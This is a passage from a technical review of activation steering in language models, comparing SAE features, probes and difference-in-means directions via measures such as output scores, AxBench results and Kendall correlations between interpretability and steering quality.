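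where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation and $\mathrm{Corr}_p$ the correlation across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. They call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity measures how much the direction changes the logits relative to one another. Raising every logit equally would have no effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Alignment measures whether the logits that rise are those of the concept's tokens. Responsiveness depends only on the context. Since $r$ contains only zeros and ones, it equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which is 0.5 when the concept already has a probability of one half, but only about 0.03 when it has a probability of one in a thousand.

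Shafran and Geva then steered four models with difference-in-means vectors for 50 concepts, in 16,000 passages of web text. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, the concept's probability rose 84% less when capacity was low and 95% less when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering could make the concept less probable. These results partly follow from the formula itself, which multiplies the factors. The experiment also shows that the formula describes actual steering well enough to be useful, and that all three factors vary a lot between ordinary contexts.

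#### Later layers may not read the direction

Capacity was very unevenly spread. The later layers were sensitive mainly to the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. A direction chosen for some other reason can easily lie mostly outside this set. Difference-in-means vectors had 26% more capacity than probes, which fits the argument about filters and patterns.

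To test whether low capacity was limiting the probes' ability to steer, Shafran and Geva trained new probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest capacity. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe learns therefore helps slightly with detection but interferes with steering. They didn't test SAE features, so the result supports this explanation for decoder directions only indirectly.

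In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B about places and people that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model invented an answer about 70% of the time, although a linear probe could separate real from invented names perfectly. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times didn't make the model refuse more often.

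This shows that a selective feature may not control the behaviour one hopes to link to it. It is weaker evidence that the feature fails to produce its own concept, because recognising an unfamiliar name is different from declining to answer. A feature for unfamiliar names might well make a model write more of them, but the experiment did not measure this.

Galeone and colleagues also found a direction that both detected and controlled a behaviour. It separated answers with plain JSON, a data format, from answers that wrapped the JSON in code-block markers, and adding it removed the markers every time. They had built it from the output vectors of the two competing tokens, so the final layer was certain to use it. Contrary to their hopes, the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one did not predict whether a behaviour could be steered. There is little reason to expect it to,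 because the angle leaves out the Jacobian.

#### The direction may describe an earlier word

At each token, the residual stream contains information about both the text so far and the next word. For example, one SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on every token that follows a punctuation mark. Later layers may need this information for grammar or capitalisation. If so, amplifying the feature would have much the same effect as a punctuation mark having just appeared, which is different from making one more likely to come next.

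Adding the same direction can also have different effects at different tokens. Shafran and Geva gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and calculated the effect of adding a direction for green at each position. The output was most sensitive to changes at the last token, where the model produces its answer. But adding the direction at the earlier word "green" raised the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as adding it at the last token, because the direction's alignment was 0.88 at the earlier word and only 0.14 at the last token.

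#### The effect may change with the context

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how all the logits changed. Few features changed the logits in a consistent direction. Removing a feature always moves the residual stream along the feature's decoder direction, so any difference in the direction of the logit change comes from the later layers.

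Features for copying words or applying rules stated in the prompt had the most scattered effects, but removing them could still greatly reduce accuracy. In one task, the model had to give the arbitrary label that the prompt assigned to a word. Removing nine features cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active ones left it at 93.6% on average. Such features seem to support an operation whose result depends on the prompt, so they have no single set of words to promote. Hoang and colleagues selected these features because they were active regardless of the answer, which makes the scatter less surprising. But features for facts, such as which country a city is in, usually had effects in several directions too.

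The best direction to add for a given concept depends on the text. Shafran and Geva computed the direction that would most increase a concept's probability in each of several contexts. In most of the models, the cosine similarity between the directions for the same concept stayed below 0.2, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Different directions could still have had the same effect, so they also tested each direction in the other contexts. It kept less than 10% of the best possible alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones. A decoder direction is the same in every context, so it can't be the best direction for all of them.

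#### The concept may be spread over several features

An SAE can divide what a person would call one concept among many features, so amplifying one of them adds only part of the pattern. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed a probe's whole direction from the residual stream, which changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of the statements tested. Removing the 16 SAE features closest to that direction changed it on only 6.8%, and removing a different 16, chosen because the output was also sensitive to them, changed it on 12.1%. A single feature was therefore unlikely to have the full effect. The probe was a good detector, but similarity to its direction was a poor guide to which features affected the model's behaviour.

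How the concept is divided among features depends on the SAE as well as on the model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studied features for individual tokens, whose meaning is in little doubt. The feature for a given token could be necessary in one family of SAEs but redundant in another. Like the experiment with the probe, this one removed features rather than amplifying them. A feature that is redundant because others make up for its removal can still have an effect when amplified.

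#### There may be no suitable direction

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to make a model answer correctly more often by using directions related to whether it was about to answer correctly. It tested seven methods, including a probe's weights, a difference in means and three that involved training for this purpose. They changed the answers, but none consistently improved them on new questions. A signal that predicts a correct answer may partly reflect how easy the question is, and amplifying it would not give the model knowledge it lacks.

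### Where the linear account stops holding

The first-order formula uses the Jacobian at the original activations. A large coefficient moves the stream far from them, to a point where the later layers may respond quite differently. One reason is that transformers rescale the stream to a roughly standard length before each layer reads it. For a large enough $\alpha$, the rescaled vector points almost entirely along $d$:

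$$\frac{x + \alpha d}{\lVert x + \alpha d \rVert} \;\to\; \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert} \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

Doubling the coefficient then changes little, although the linear formula predicts twice the effect. The layers also receive less and less of the original context, which the model needs to produce a sensible sentence.

There is no general coefficient at which this begins. Shafran and Geva found that a local approximation based on the Jacobian predicted the overall size of the change in the next-token distribution well across a wide range of coefficients. Predicting the overall size is a weaker test than predicting which words become more probable. While the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already in the top 2.5% of the vocabulary. That top 2.5% still contains thousands of tokens, but the result means that steering mostly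 added probability to words the context already allowed. In Llama and Mistral, substantial probability moved to other words only at coefficients of 10 or more, when fluency was already poor.

The text can change suddenly even if the formula holds. In the JSON experiment, Galeone and colleagues saw code-block markers in every answer at coefficients below 2.5 and in none above 3.5. The logits may have changed steadily throughout, with the text switching only when one token's logit overtook the other's. When the coefficient was too large, their Gemma model repeated "Paris" and their Llama model repeated "Tok", the beginning of "Tokyo". Their Qwen model did not collapse in the range they tested, which they attribute to its much longer residual vectors, since the same push changed them proportionally less.

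## Features that track the input and features that drive the output

A feature's activations don't show how later layers will use its decoder direction. We can test this more directly by amplifying the feature and checking which words become more probable. Some features promote a clear set of words, while others mainly reflect the text the model has just processed.

Paulo and colleagues introduced the term "output feature" for a feature whose effect on the text is easy to explain. Their example, from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, makes the model write words related to reputation. It is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, so the passages that activate it have no simple description.

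They then scored features at this layer in two ways. The fuzzing score rated a label written from the passages that activate the feature, and the intervention score rated a label written from the feature's effects. A strong enough push makes almost any feature's output predictable, so they compared interventions that changed the model's predictions by the same amount. The two scores had a slight negative correlation, so features with unclear activations tended to have slightly clearer effects. This weak correlation comes from a single layer, but it suggests that labels based on activations miss some features with understandable effects.

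### The logit lens

The logit lens is a quick way to guess which words a vector promotes. It takes a vector from an earlier layer and applies the model's final matrix, which normally turns the last layer's vector into logits, skipping the layers in between. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) tried this on GPT-2 and found that vectors from the middle layers already produced sensible guesses about the next word, and that the guesses gradually approached the model's final prediction in later layers. One likely reason is that each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next.

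Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied the same idea to SAE features. For a feature with decoder direction $d_i$, the lens gives

$$\ell_i = W_U^\top\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

where $W_U$ is the final matrix and $\mathrm{LN}$ is the normalisation that the model applies just before it. The tokens with the highest values in $\ell_i$ are the ones the feature would promote if its direction reached the end of the network unchanged.

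In effect, the logit lens replaces the Jacobian of the later layers with one fixed matrix, so it gives the same result in every context. It should be most accurate near the end of the network, where few layers remain. nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only some of the information in the activations. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that, in an example with GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

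### Labels based on a feature's effects

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares three sources of evidence for labelling a feature. The usual method gives a language model the passages that activate the feature most. VocabProj instead gives the labelling model the feature's top and bottom 50 tokens under the logit lens. TokenChange clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random snippets of text and gives the labelling model the 20 tokens whose logits change most. VocabProj needs only a matrix multiplication, while TokenChange runs the model and so includes the effect of the later layers.

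One experiment tested whether a label described a feature's effect. The model continued openings such as "I think" with the feature amplified, and also with each of two randomly chosen features amplified instead. A judge model was then given the label and the three sets of text, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked correctly for 49.2% of the labels based on activations, 56.5% of those from VocabProj and 54.9% of those from TokenChange. If the judge guessed at random whenever a label was no help, only about 24% of the activation-based labels and about 35% of the VocabProj labels were informative about the feature's effect. Labels based on output are therefore far from reliable too. The low scores may be partly due to the test, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues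 describe as fairly noisy.

Activation-based labels were usually better at predicting which sentences would activate a feature. Labels that combined input and output evidence did best, and for Gemma they beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both the input and output tests.

The text that activates a feature is often related to the words the feature promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the activation-based and VocabProj labels of 100 features and judged 41% of the pairs to be similar. In another 23%, the VocabProj label was a broader version of the activation-based label, and in a further 23% the two labels made sense only in combination. One feature is active on text about competition in business and promotes words about war, a connection that appears in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The remaining 13% of pairs had no clear relation.

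Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used an AI agent to describe what activates each of 250 features in Gemma 2 2B and what output each one promotes. They kept the 215 features for which both descriptions passed their tests. In 70.7% of these, the two descriptions had different meanings. Most of the differing descriptions were still related. For example, one feature is active on text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations like Malibu and Puglia. About 7% had no evident connection, including a feature in the first layer that is active on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

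Amplifying the tourism feature may therefore produce text about Malibu that never mentions tourism. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how strictly one interprets the label.

### The input score and the output score

Arad and colleagues replaced written labels with two numbers. Both use $L_i$, the feature's top 20 tokens under the logit lens, as a stand-in for its concept.

For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and find the most active token in each. If $T$ is the collection of these tokens, the score is the share of them that are also in the top 20:

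$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L_i\}|}{|T|}$$

If the most active token is in $L_i$ for 37 out of 45 sentences, the input score is 0.82.

The input score differs from activation selectivity. Suppose a feature is active on adjectives such as "curly" whenever "hair" comes next, and its top tokens are all forms of "hair". It could predict "hair" perfectly and still have an input score of 0, because it is never active on "hair" itself. The score also uses only sentences that activate the feature, so it doesn't account for sentences the feature misses. A negative relationship between input and output scores would therefore not show that features that are good at detecting a concept are bad at steering.

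The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues run the model on the prompt "In my experience,", which doesn't call for any particular topic. They find the highest activation of any feature on that prompt, multiply it by 10 and add the result to the activation of the feature they are testing. Among the 20 tokens in $L_i$, they then take the one that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If this token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they compute

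$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{unsteered}}$$

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Suppose "hair" has rank 5,000 and a probability of 0.00001 without steering, and rank 1 and a probability of 0.81 with it. Then

$$P_{\mathrm{unsteered}} = \left(1 - \frac{5{,}000}{256{,}000}\right) \times 0.00001 \approx 0.0000098$$

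$$P_{\mathrm{steered}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{256{,}000}\right) \times 0.81 \approx 0.809997$$

and the output score is about 0.80999. Simply subtracting the two probabilities gives the same result to five decimal places.

The rank hardly matters in any other case either. If a token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, then $r$ tokens have a probability of at least $p$, so $rp$ can't be more than 1. The rank term subtracts $rp/|V|$, so it never lowers $P$ by more than 1/256,000, or about 0.000004. The output score is therefore almost exactly the increase in one token's probability after one prompt. Since that token is usually very unlikely after a neutral prompt, Arad and colleagues note that the steered run alone is enough to compute the score.

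The output score uses a single token, so it favours features that promote one word over features that promote many. A feature that raised each of its 20 tokens to a probability of 5% would guarantee that the next token was one of them, but its output score would be only about 0.05. A feature that gave 60% to one of its tokens and nothing to the other 19 would score 0.6. A broad concept such as legal reasoning has no single word that should come next, and some concepts, such as a position in the text, have no words of their own.

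The coefficient of 10 is also larger than necessary to steer most features. In the successful examples published by Arad and colleagues, the best coefficient is between 1.6 and 6. A high output score shows that strong steering leads to one of the feature's own tokens, but not that weaker steering will produce a fluent sentence containing that token.

Their formula replaces the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction and leaves out the reconstruction error, which Templeton and colleagues added back. Omitting the error could therefore cause some of the change in the model's prediction. It is unlikely to produce a high output score, though, because there is no reason for the omission to favour the feature's own 20 tokens.

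### How the scores change with depth

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for a total of 2,600 features in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger. In the first half of each network, input scores were mostly high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Both scores were low in between, where features may serve as intermediate steps that don't correspond to a word just read or one about to be written.

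The early part of this pattern depends partly on Gemma's use of the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end. A direction that records that the current word is "primary" can therefore look, through the logit lens, like one that promotes "primary". Llama 3.1 8B has a separate matrix for each job, which allowed Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, to distinguish directions that record a word from those that promote it. They counted the features at each layer whose top tokens formed a coherent group, such as different forms of one word.

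In Llama, almost no early features passed the comparison between decoder directions and the output matrix, but over 50% passed at the last layer. In the comparison between encoder directions and the input matrix, the share that passed was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network. The shift from reading words to predicting them therefore also appears in a model from another family. But the input score would not measure this shift properly in Llama, because it checks for the activating tokens in a list that comes from the output matrix, and that list is usually incoherent in early layers.

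Arad and colleagues answer the objection that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers by pointing out that many features have coherent top tokens even at layers 0 and 1, citing the high input scores as confirmation. This shows that the lists of top tokens are readable, but not that amplifying a feature promotes the tokens on its list. Liu and colleagues warn that in early layers the lens often just returns the words that activated the feature. If the feature promotes something else, its output score will be close to zero no matter how well it steers towards that.

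SAE features in AxBench steered slightly better at the earlier of the two layers tested in the 2B model, which is another reason not to read too much into the low output scores in early layers. The best layer for finding features with high output scores may not be the best layer for steering.

When a feature's top tokens are coherent, there is good evidence that they are informative about its effect on the output. Liu and Deng removed such features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the prompts that activated them most. They compared each with a feature that was active at the same position and had an equally large effect on the residual stream, but had incoherent top tokens. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the coherent feature changed the logit of its top token more. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison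 features. Removing an active feature is a different test from amplifying an inactive one, but the result shows that the later layers usually preserve some of the link between these features and their top tokens.

### "Primary", "hair" and "contact"

Arad and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features. The first, at layer 8, is active on the word "primary", and its top tokens are all forms of that word. It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. They amplified it while the model continued "She saw a". At a low coefficient, the model wrote about a woman in the distance, and at a medium coefficient, it wrote about a teacher. At a high coefficient, it wrote "school school school" with an occasional "primary".

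As they point out, the model was continuing as if the previous word had been "primary", which is often followed by "school". They count the sentence about the teacher as showing no steering effect, but it could show a weaker form of the same effect. In that case, the feature does steer the text, but not towards the word it detects.

The other feature, at layer 22, has various forms of "hair" as its top tokens. Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.81. At the best steering coefficient, the model wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". At a higher one, it wrote only "hair". Amplifying either feature enough makes the model repeat itself, but the "hair" feature steers the text usefully at lower coefficients.

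Other examples follow the same pattern. Features for engineers and machines had high input scores but output scores of 0, and steering with them had no visible effect. A feature for crime, with an output score of 0.45, led the model to write about murder and conscience. A feature for activism, with an output score of only 0.14, led it to mention activism, but in a barely grammatical sentence.

Most features score high on at most one of the two measures. A few hybrids score high on both, but amplifying them in Gemma 2 2B often made the model write a word that commonly appears with the target word instead of the target word itself. Amplifying a feature for "contact" produced "lenses", a feature for "long" produced "term", and a feature for "have" produced "been". "Lenses" is also among the top 20 tokens of the "contact" feature, so it counts as a success under the output score, even if the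 goal was text about getting in touch with people.

To check this beyond a few examples, Arad and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The analysis applies this measure to each feature's top token and the tokens the model wrote, using only 100 to 200 word pairs per model. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 had clearly higher values, whatever their output score. Features with a high output score and a low input score had a negative average, probably because they mostly produced the top token itself, and words rarely follow themselves in ordinary text. The results support the idea that a feature active on a word often has the same effect as that word having just appeared, and suggest avoiding hybrids even when their output scores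 are high.

### Keeping only features with high output scores

If the output score identifies features that steer, discarding low-scoring features should improve the average result. To test this, Arad and colleagues amplified features while the model continued 50 neutral openings by up to 20 tokens each. They measured generation success, the average number of tokens from $L_i$ in a continuation. They tried 12 coefficients per feature and excluded any that gave a generation success above 3, since so many repeats usually meant the text was no longer coherent. They then chose the remaining coefficient with the best ratio of generation success to perplexity.

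Without a filter, generation success averaged between 0.5 and 0.6 in the two models. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. A threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by around 0.4. Keeping random sets of features of the same size made no significant difference.

Part of the gain comes from discarding early layers. Among features from roughly the last 40% of each network, generation success was about 0.8 before filtering, so avoiding early layers alone would give perhaps a third of the improvement. Filtering these later features raised the average to the same 1.1 to 1.4, so the output score is useful within the later layers too.

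The larger problem is that the output score and generation success use the same list of tokens. The output score measures whether a token from the list becomes probable after one prompt, and generation success counts tokens from the list after 50 prompts, so the two should be related. The experiment shows that a single step predicts what happens over 20 tokens, across different prompts and at smaller coefficients, which is useful because the score takes only about six seconds per feature. But it can't show that the text is about the concept a person had in mind, because the "contact" feature would do well on both measures by producing "lenses".

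### The second run of AxBench

AxBench is a more independent test, because its judge checks the text for the concept named in the feature's label and is not given the list of tokens. Arad and colleagues ran it on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with 500 features at each of layers 20 and 31. The table compares their steering scores with Wu and colleagues' published scores. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights.

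| Method | Source of score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.0001 | Arad and colleagues | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | Arad and colleagues | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | Arad and colleagues | 0.338 | 0.454 |
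| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |

With the strictest filter, the scores at layers 20 and 31 are 2.9 and 3.4 times those that Wu and colleagues reported for SAEs, which Arad and colleagues describe as a nearly threefold improvement. But their own scores were already much higher than those Wu and colleagues had reported, even without filtering. Filtering multiplied the unfiltered score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31, where about three quarters of the increase from 0.140 to 0.470 appeared before they removed any features.

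Several differences in procedure could explain this. Arad and colleagues sampled their own instructions because Wu and colleagues had not released theirs. Arad and colleagues also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, tried coefficients up to 100, and chose among them by generation success and perplexity rather than the judge's ratings.

They also averaged each rating over a concept's five answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. In AxBench, both answers score 0, so their average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. This order can never give a lower score than AxBench's, and it gives a much higher one when different answers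 fail in different ways.

Comparing the filtered features with the supervised methods is risky because Arad and colleagues took those methods' scores from Wu and colleagues and did not rerun the methods with the new judge and calculation. They state that at layer 20 the filtered features reach 90.7% of the best method's performance. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored 0.630, and a comparison with it gives 86.7%. At layer 31 the filtered features score higher than ReFT-r1, but the unfiltered ones already came close to it, and both score well below LoRA. In the abstract of the published version, Arad and colleagues write that filtered SAEs match existing supervised methods, but these numbers are not enough to establish that.

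The filtered averages also cover only concepts whose features pass the filter, while ReFT-r1's average covers every concept. A filtered SAE can't steer toward a concept whose feature has been discarded. If half of the features at layer 20 passed the strictest filter and the others counted as zero, the average over all concepts would be 0.273, a little lower than without the filter. The concepts that pass may also be easier for every method, especially if they are mostly single words. A fair comparison would score ReFT-r1 on the same concepts.

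Filtering is still useful to someone who can choose among several features or who prefers no steering to bad steering. The gain at layer 20 also suggests that SAEs did poorly in AxBench partly because of which features were chosen.

### Tests in other settings

Liu and colleagues tried the same output-score filter on 500 features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and found no benefit. They used the original AxBench code and judge, and applied every filter to the same set of generated answers. The average score without a filter was 0.140. Over the whole range of cut-offs, a filter based on their agent's descriptions did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output-score filter. These figures imply that filtering by output score was about 6% worse than not filtering.

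In the smaller model, features with high output scores less reliably gave fluent answers that followed the instruction. Coefficients of 3 and above mostly produced repetition, so a direction could easily make the model write that direction's own tokens instead of a good answer. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test on the 9B model and don't consider their result a refutation. The two studies differ in model, judge, instructions and rule for choosing coefficients, and nobody can yet say which difference made the filter stop working.

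Selecting features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token may work better than selecting them by output score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports steering scores 52.52% higher with this method.

Even features that pass a test of their effect on the output can be hard to use. To find features that make a model refuse requests more often, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, selected features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and kept only those that measurably shifted the model's predictions when clamped. They then looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 features achieved this, at coefficients between 2 and 10. At layer 36 of the 9B model, 46 of 100 did not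 at any coefficient tested, up to 20. The keyword-based classifier caught only 57.5% of refusals, so some features probably worked at lower coefficients than those recorded. But the initial test also did not check whether a feature shifted the next token's probabilities towards refusal or towards something else.

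## Interpretability scores and steering scores across ninety SAEs

Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs to find out whether the interpretability of features predicts how well they steer. If it did, researchers could skip most of the steering tests. In the study, the steering test, AxBench, took 15 to 23 hours per SAE, while the interpretability test took about 10 minutes.

### The SAEs and the two scores

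The ninety SAEs included 30 for each of three models, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B, all trained on one layer near the middle of the model. Each SAE had about 16,000 features. Each set of 30 covered every combination of five architectures and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token. The architectures differ in how they keep most features inactive. For example, TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations, while Gated calculates separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.

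The interpretability score comes from SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. It is a version of the detection test that Paulo and colleagues introduced. A language model describes a feature from 15 short passages, then predicts which of 14 new passages activate it. Four of the new passages activate the feature, and ten are random. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions, and the SAE's score is the average over 100 random features.

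This test is probably easier for sparse SAEs. On average, a feature is active on about 0.3% of tokens in the sparsest SAEs and 5% in the densest. If active tokens occurred independently, a random 21-token passage would activate a given feature about 6% of the time in the sparsest SAEs and 66% of the time in the densest. Answering "no" for every random passage would therefore work well for the sparse SAEs and badly for the dense ones.

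A high interpretability score also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on ordinary models and on copies with random weights. In many cases, descriptions of the features predicted their activations about equally well for both, although the gap was wider in small models. A model with random weights can't write sensible text, so its features can have good descriptions without being useful for steering.

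Wang and colleagues measured steering by running AxBench on the same 100 features per SAE, with six possible coefficients. The judge checked the steered text for the concept named in each feature's automatically written description. A bad description could therefore lower both the interpretability score and the steering score, which would create a positive association between them even if the features were equally good.

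### Kendall's rank coefficient

Wang and colleagues measured the association with Kendall's rank coefficient, which compares every possible pair of SAEs. A pair agrees if the more interpretable SAE also has the higher steering score, and disagrees if it has the lower one. Without ties, the coefficient is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose four SAEs have interpretability scores of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 and, in the same order, steering scores of 0.12, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.15. Of the six possible pairs of SAEs, the two scores put four in the same order. They put the first and second SAEs in opposite orders, and also the third and fourth. The coefficient is therefore $(4-2)/6 \approx 0.33$. It would be 1 if both scores ranked all the SAEs in the same order and −1 if the rankings were reversed. Wang and colleagues used a version called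 $\tau_b$, which adjusts for ties.

### A weak association that depends on sparsity

Across all 90 SAEs, the coefficient was 0.298. The more interpretable SAE had the higher steering score in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

| Group | SAEs | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 0.298 | 0.159 to 0.419 |
| About 50 active features | 15 | 0.543 | 0.158 to 0.874 |
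| About 80 | 15 | 0.352 | 0.000 to 0.630 |
| About 160 | 15 | 0.181 | −0.250 to 0.546 |
| About 320 | 15 | 0.181 | −0.158 to 0.521 |
| About 520 | 15 | −0.219 | −0.591 to 0.165 |
| About 820 | 15 | −0.048 | −0.441 to 0.375 |
| Gated architecture | 18 | −0.203 | −0.549 to 0.192 |

The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among the densest. It was negative for the Gated architecture and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the other four. These groups are small, and the interval for every negative coefficient includes zero, so there is no good evidence that interpretable SAEs steer worse in any group. Jørgensen and Hansen later found evidence that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering.

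Two properties vary within each group, although Wang and colleagues describe the groups as controlled comparisons in which only one varies. For example, the 15 SAEs with the same sparsity come from three models and five architectures.

Sparsity may explain much of the overall association. The coefficient averages only 0.165 within the six sparsity levels (interval −0.029 to 0.359). SAEs that explained more of the variance in the activations, as dense ones usually do, were less interpretable (−0.405) and steered slightly worse (−0.195). Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between interpretability and steering to training, which rewards accurate reconstruction rather than control over the output. They may be right, but the same correlations would appear if sparsity improved both.

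Measurement noise could make a real association look weaker than it is. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated the interpretability test on one SAE with different random seeds and calculated that a difference of 0.016 between two runs is large enough to be reliable. That is small compared with the range of scores across the 90 SAEs, which is roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

Steering scores are probably noisier than interpretability scores. Each SAE's steering score is an average over 500 answers, and an average near 0.15 means that most answers scored zero. The standard error is therefore probably 0.02 or more, while the averages for the five architectures within a model differ by only 0.03 to 0.06.

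### Whole SAEs and single features

These coefficients compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a more interpretable feature steers better. One SAE could have higher averages than another on both measures even if, within each SAE, the most interpretable features steered no better than the rest.

In an appendix to the final version of their paper, Wang and colleagues compared the two scores for individual features. Highly interpretable features had steering scores across the full range, and features that steered well had interpretability scores across almost the full range. When they steered with only the most interpretable 10% of features in each SAE, the average steering score fell by 35% in Gemma 2 2B and 19% in Gemma 2 9B, but rose by 10% in Qwen. This is more direct evidence that interpretability scores are a poor way to choose features for steering.

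Vague labels may be part of the reason. In one of the paper's examples, a feature for the symbol pi in mathematical expressions has a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of 0. Another feature, labeled "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", has an interpretability score of only 0.57 but a steering score of 1.32. That label fits almost any text, so the judge could find the concept in an answer that steering hadn't changed. A vague label can therefore lower a feature's interpretability score and raise its steering score, whatever the feature does.

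### Selecting features by a change in confidence

Wang and colleagues suspected that the association was weak because many features barely steer the model. They introduced Delta Token Confidence to find the features that do. It measures how amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token.

They first run the model on a neutral prompt, "From my experience,", and record the probability of each possible next token. They then run it again with one feature amplified by a factor of 10. For each run, they compute

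$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_{(i)}$$

where $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest probability, and take the difference:

$$\Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\mathrm{steered}}) - C_k(p_{\mathrm{unsteered}})$$

They set $k = 1$, so only the probability of the most likely token matters. If amplifying a feature raises that probability from 0.10 to 0.40, $C_1$ falls from 2.30 to 0.92 and $\Delta C_1$ is about −1.39. If the probability falls from 0.10 to 0.02, $\Delta C_1$ is about 1.61.

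Wang and colleagues treat a lower $C_k$ as higher confidence for any $k$, but this holds only for $k = 1$. When the model is almost certain of one token, the others have tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms. With a larger $k$, these logarithms make $C_k$ high, as *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) explains.

The paper is also unclear about exactly how the feature is amplified. According to the main text, all other features keep their activations, but according to the appendix, they are set to zero. Both descriptions multiply the feature's activation by 10, which would have no effect on a feature that is inactive on the prompt, so the actual procedure may be different.

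Wang and colleagues rank the features by $\Delta C_1$, then form groups from both ends of the ranking. The groups contain the one to five most extreme features at each end, or the most extreme 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%. They test the groups on AxBench and keep the one with the best result for each SAE.

### Why a measure that ignores the concept could work

The formula does not refer to the concept. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would get the same value whether it made "bridge" or "the" more probable. $\Delta C_1$ can be zero even when the most likely token changes, for example from "I" at 30% before steering to "bridge" at 30% afterwards.

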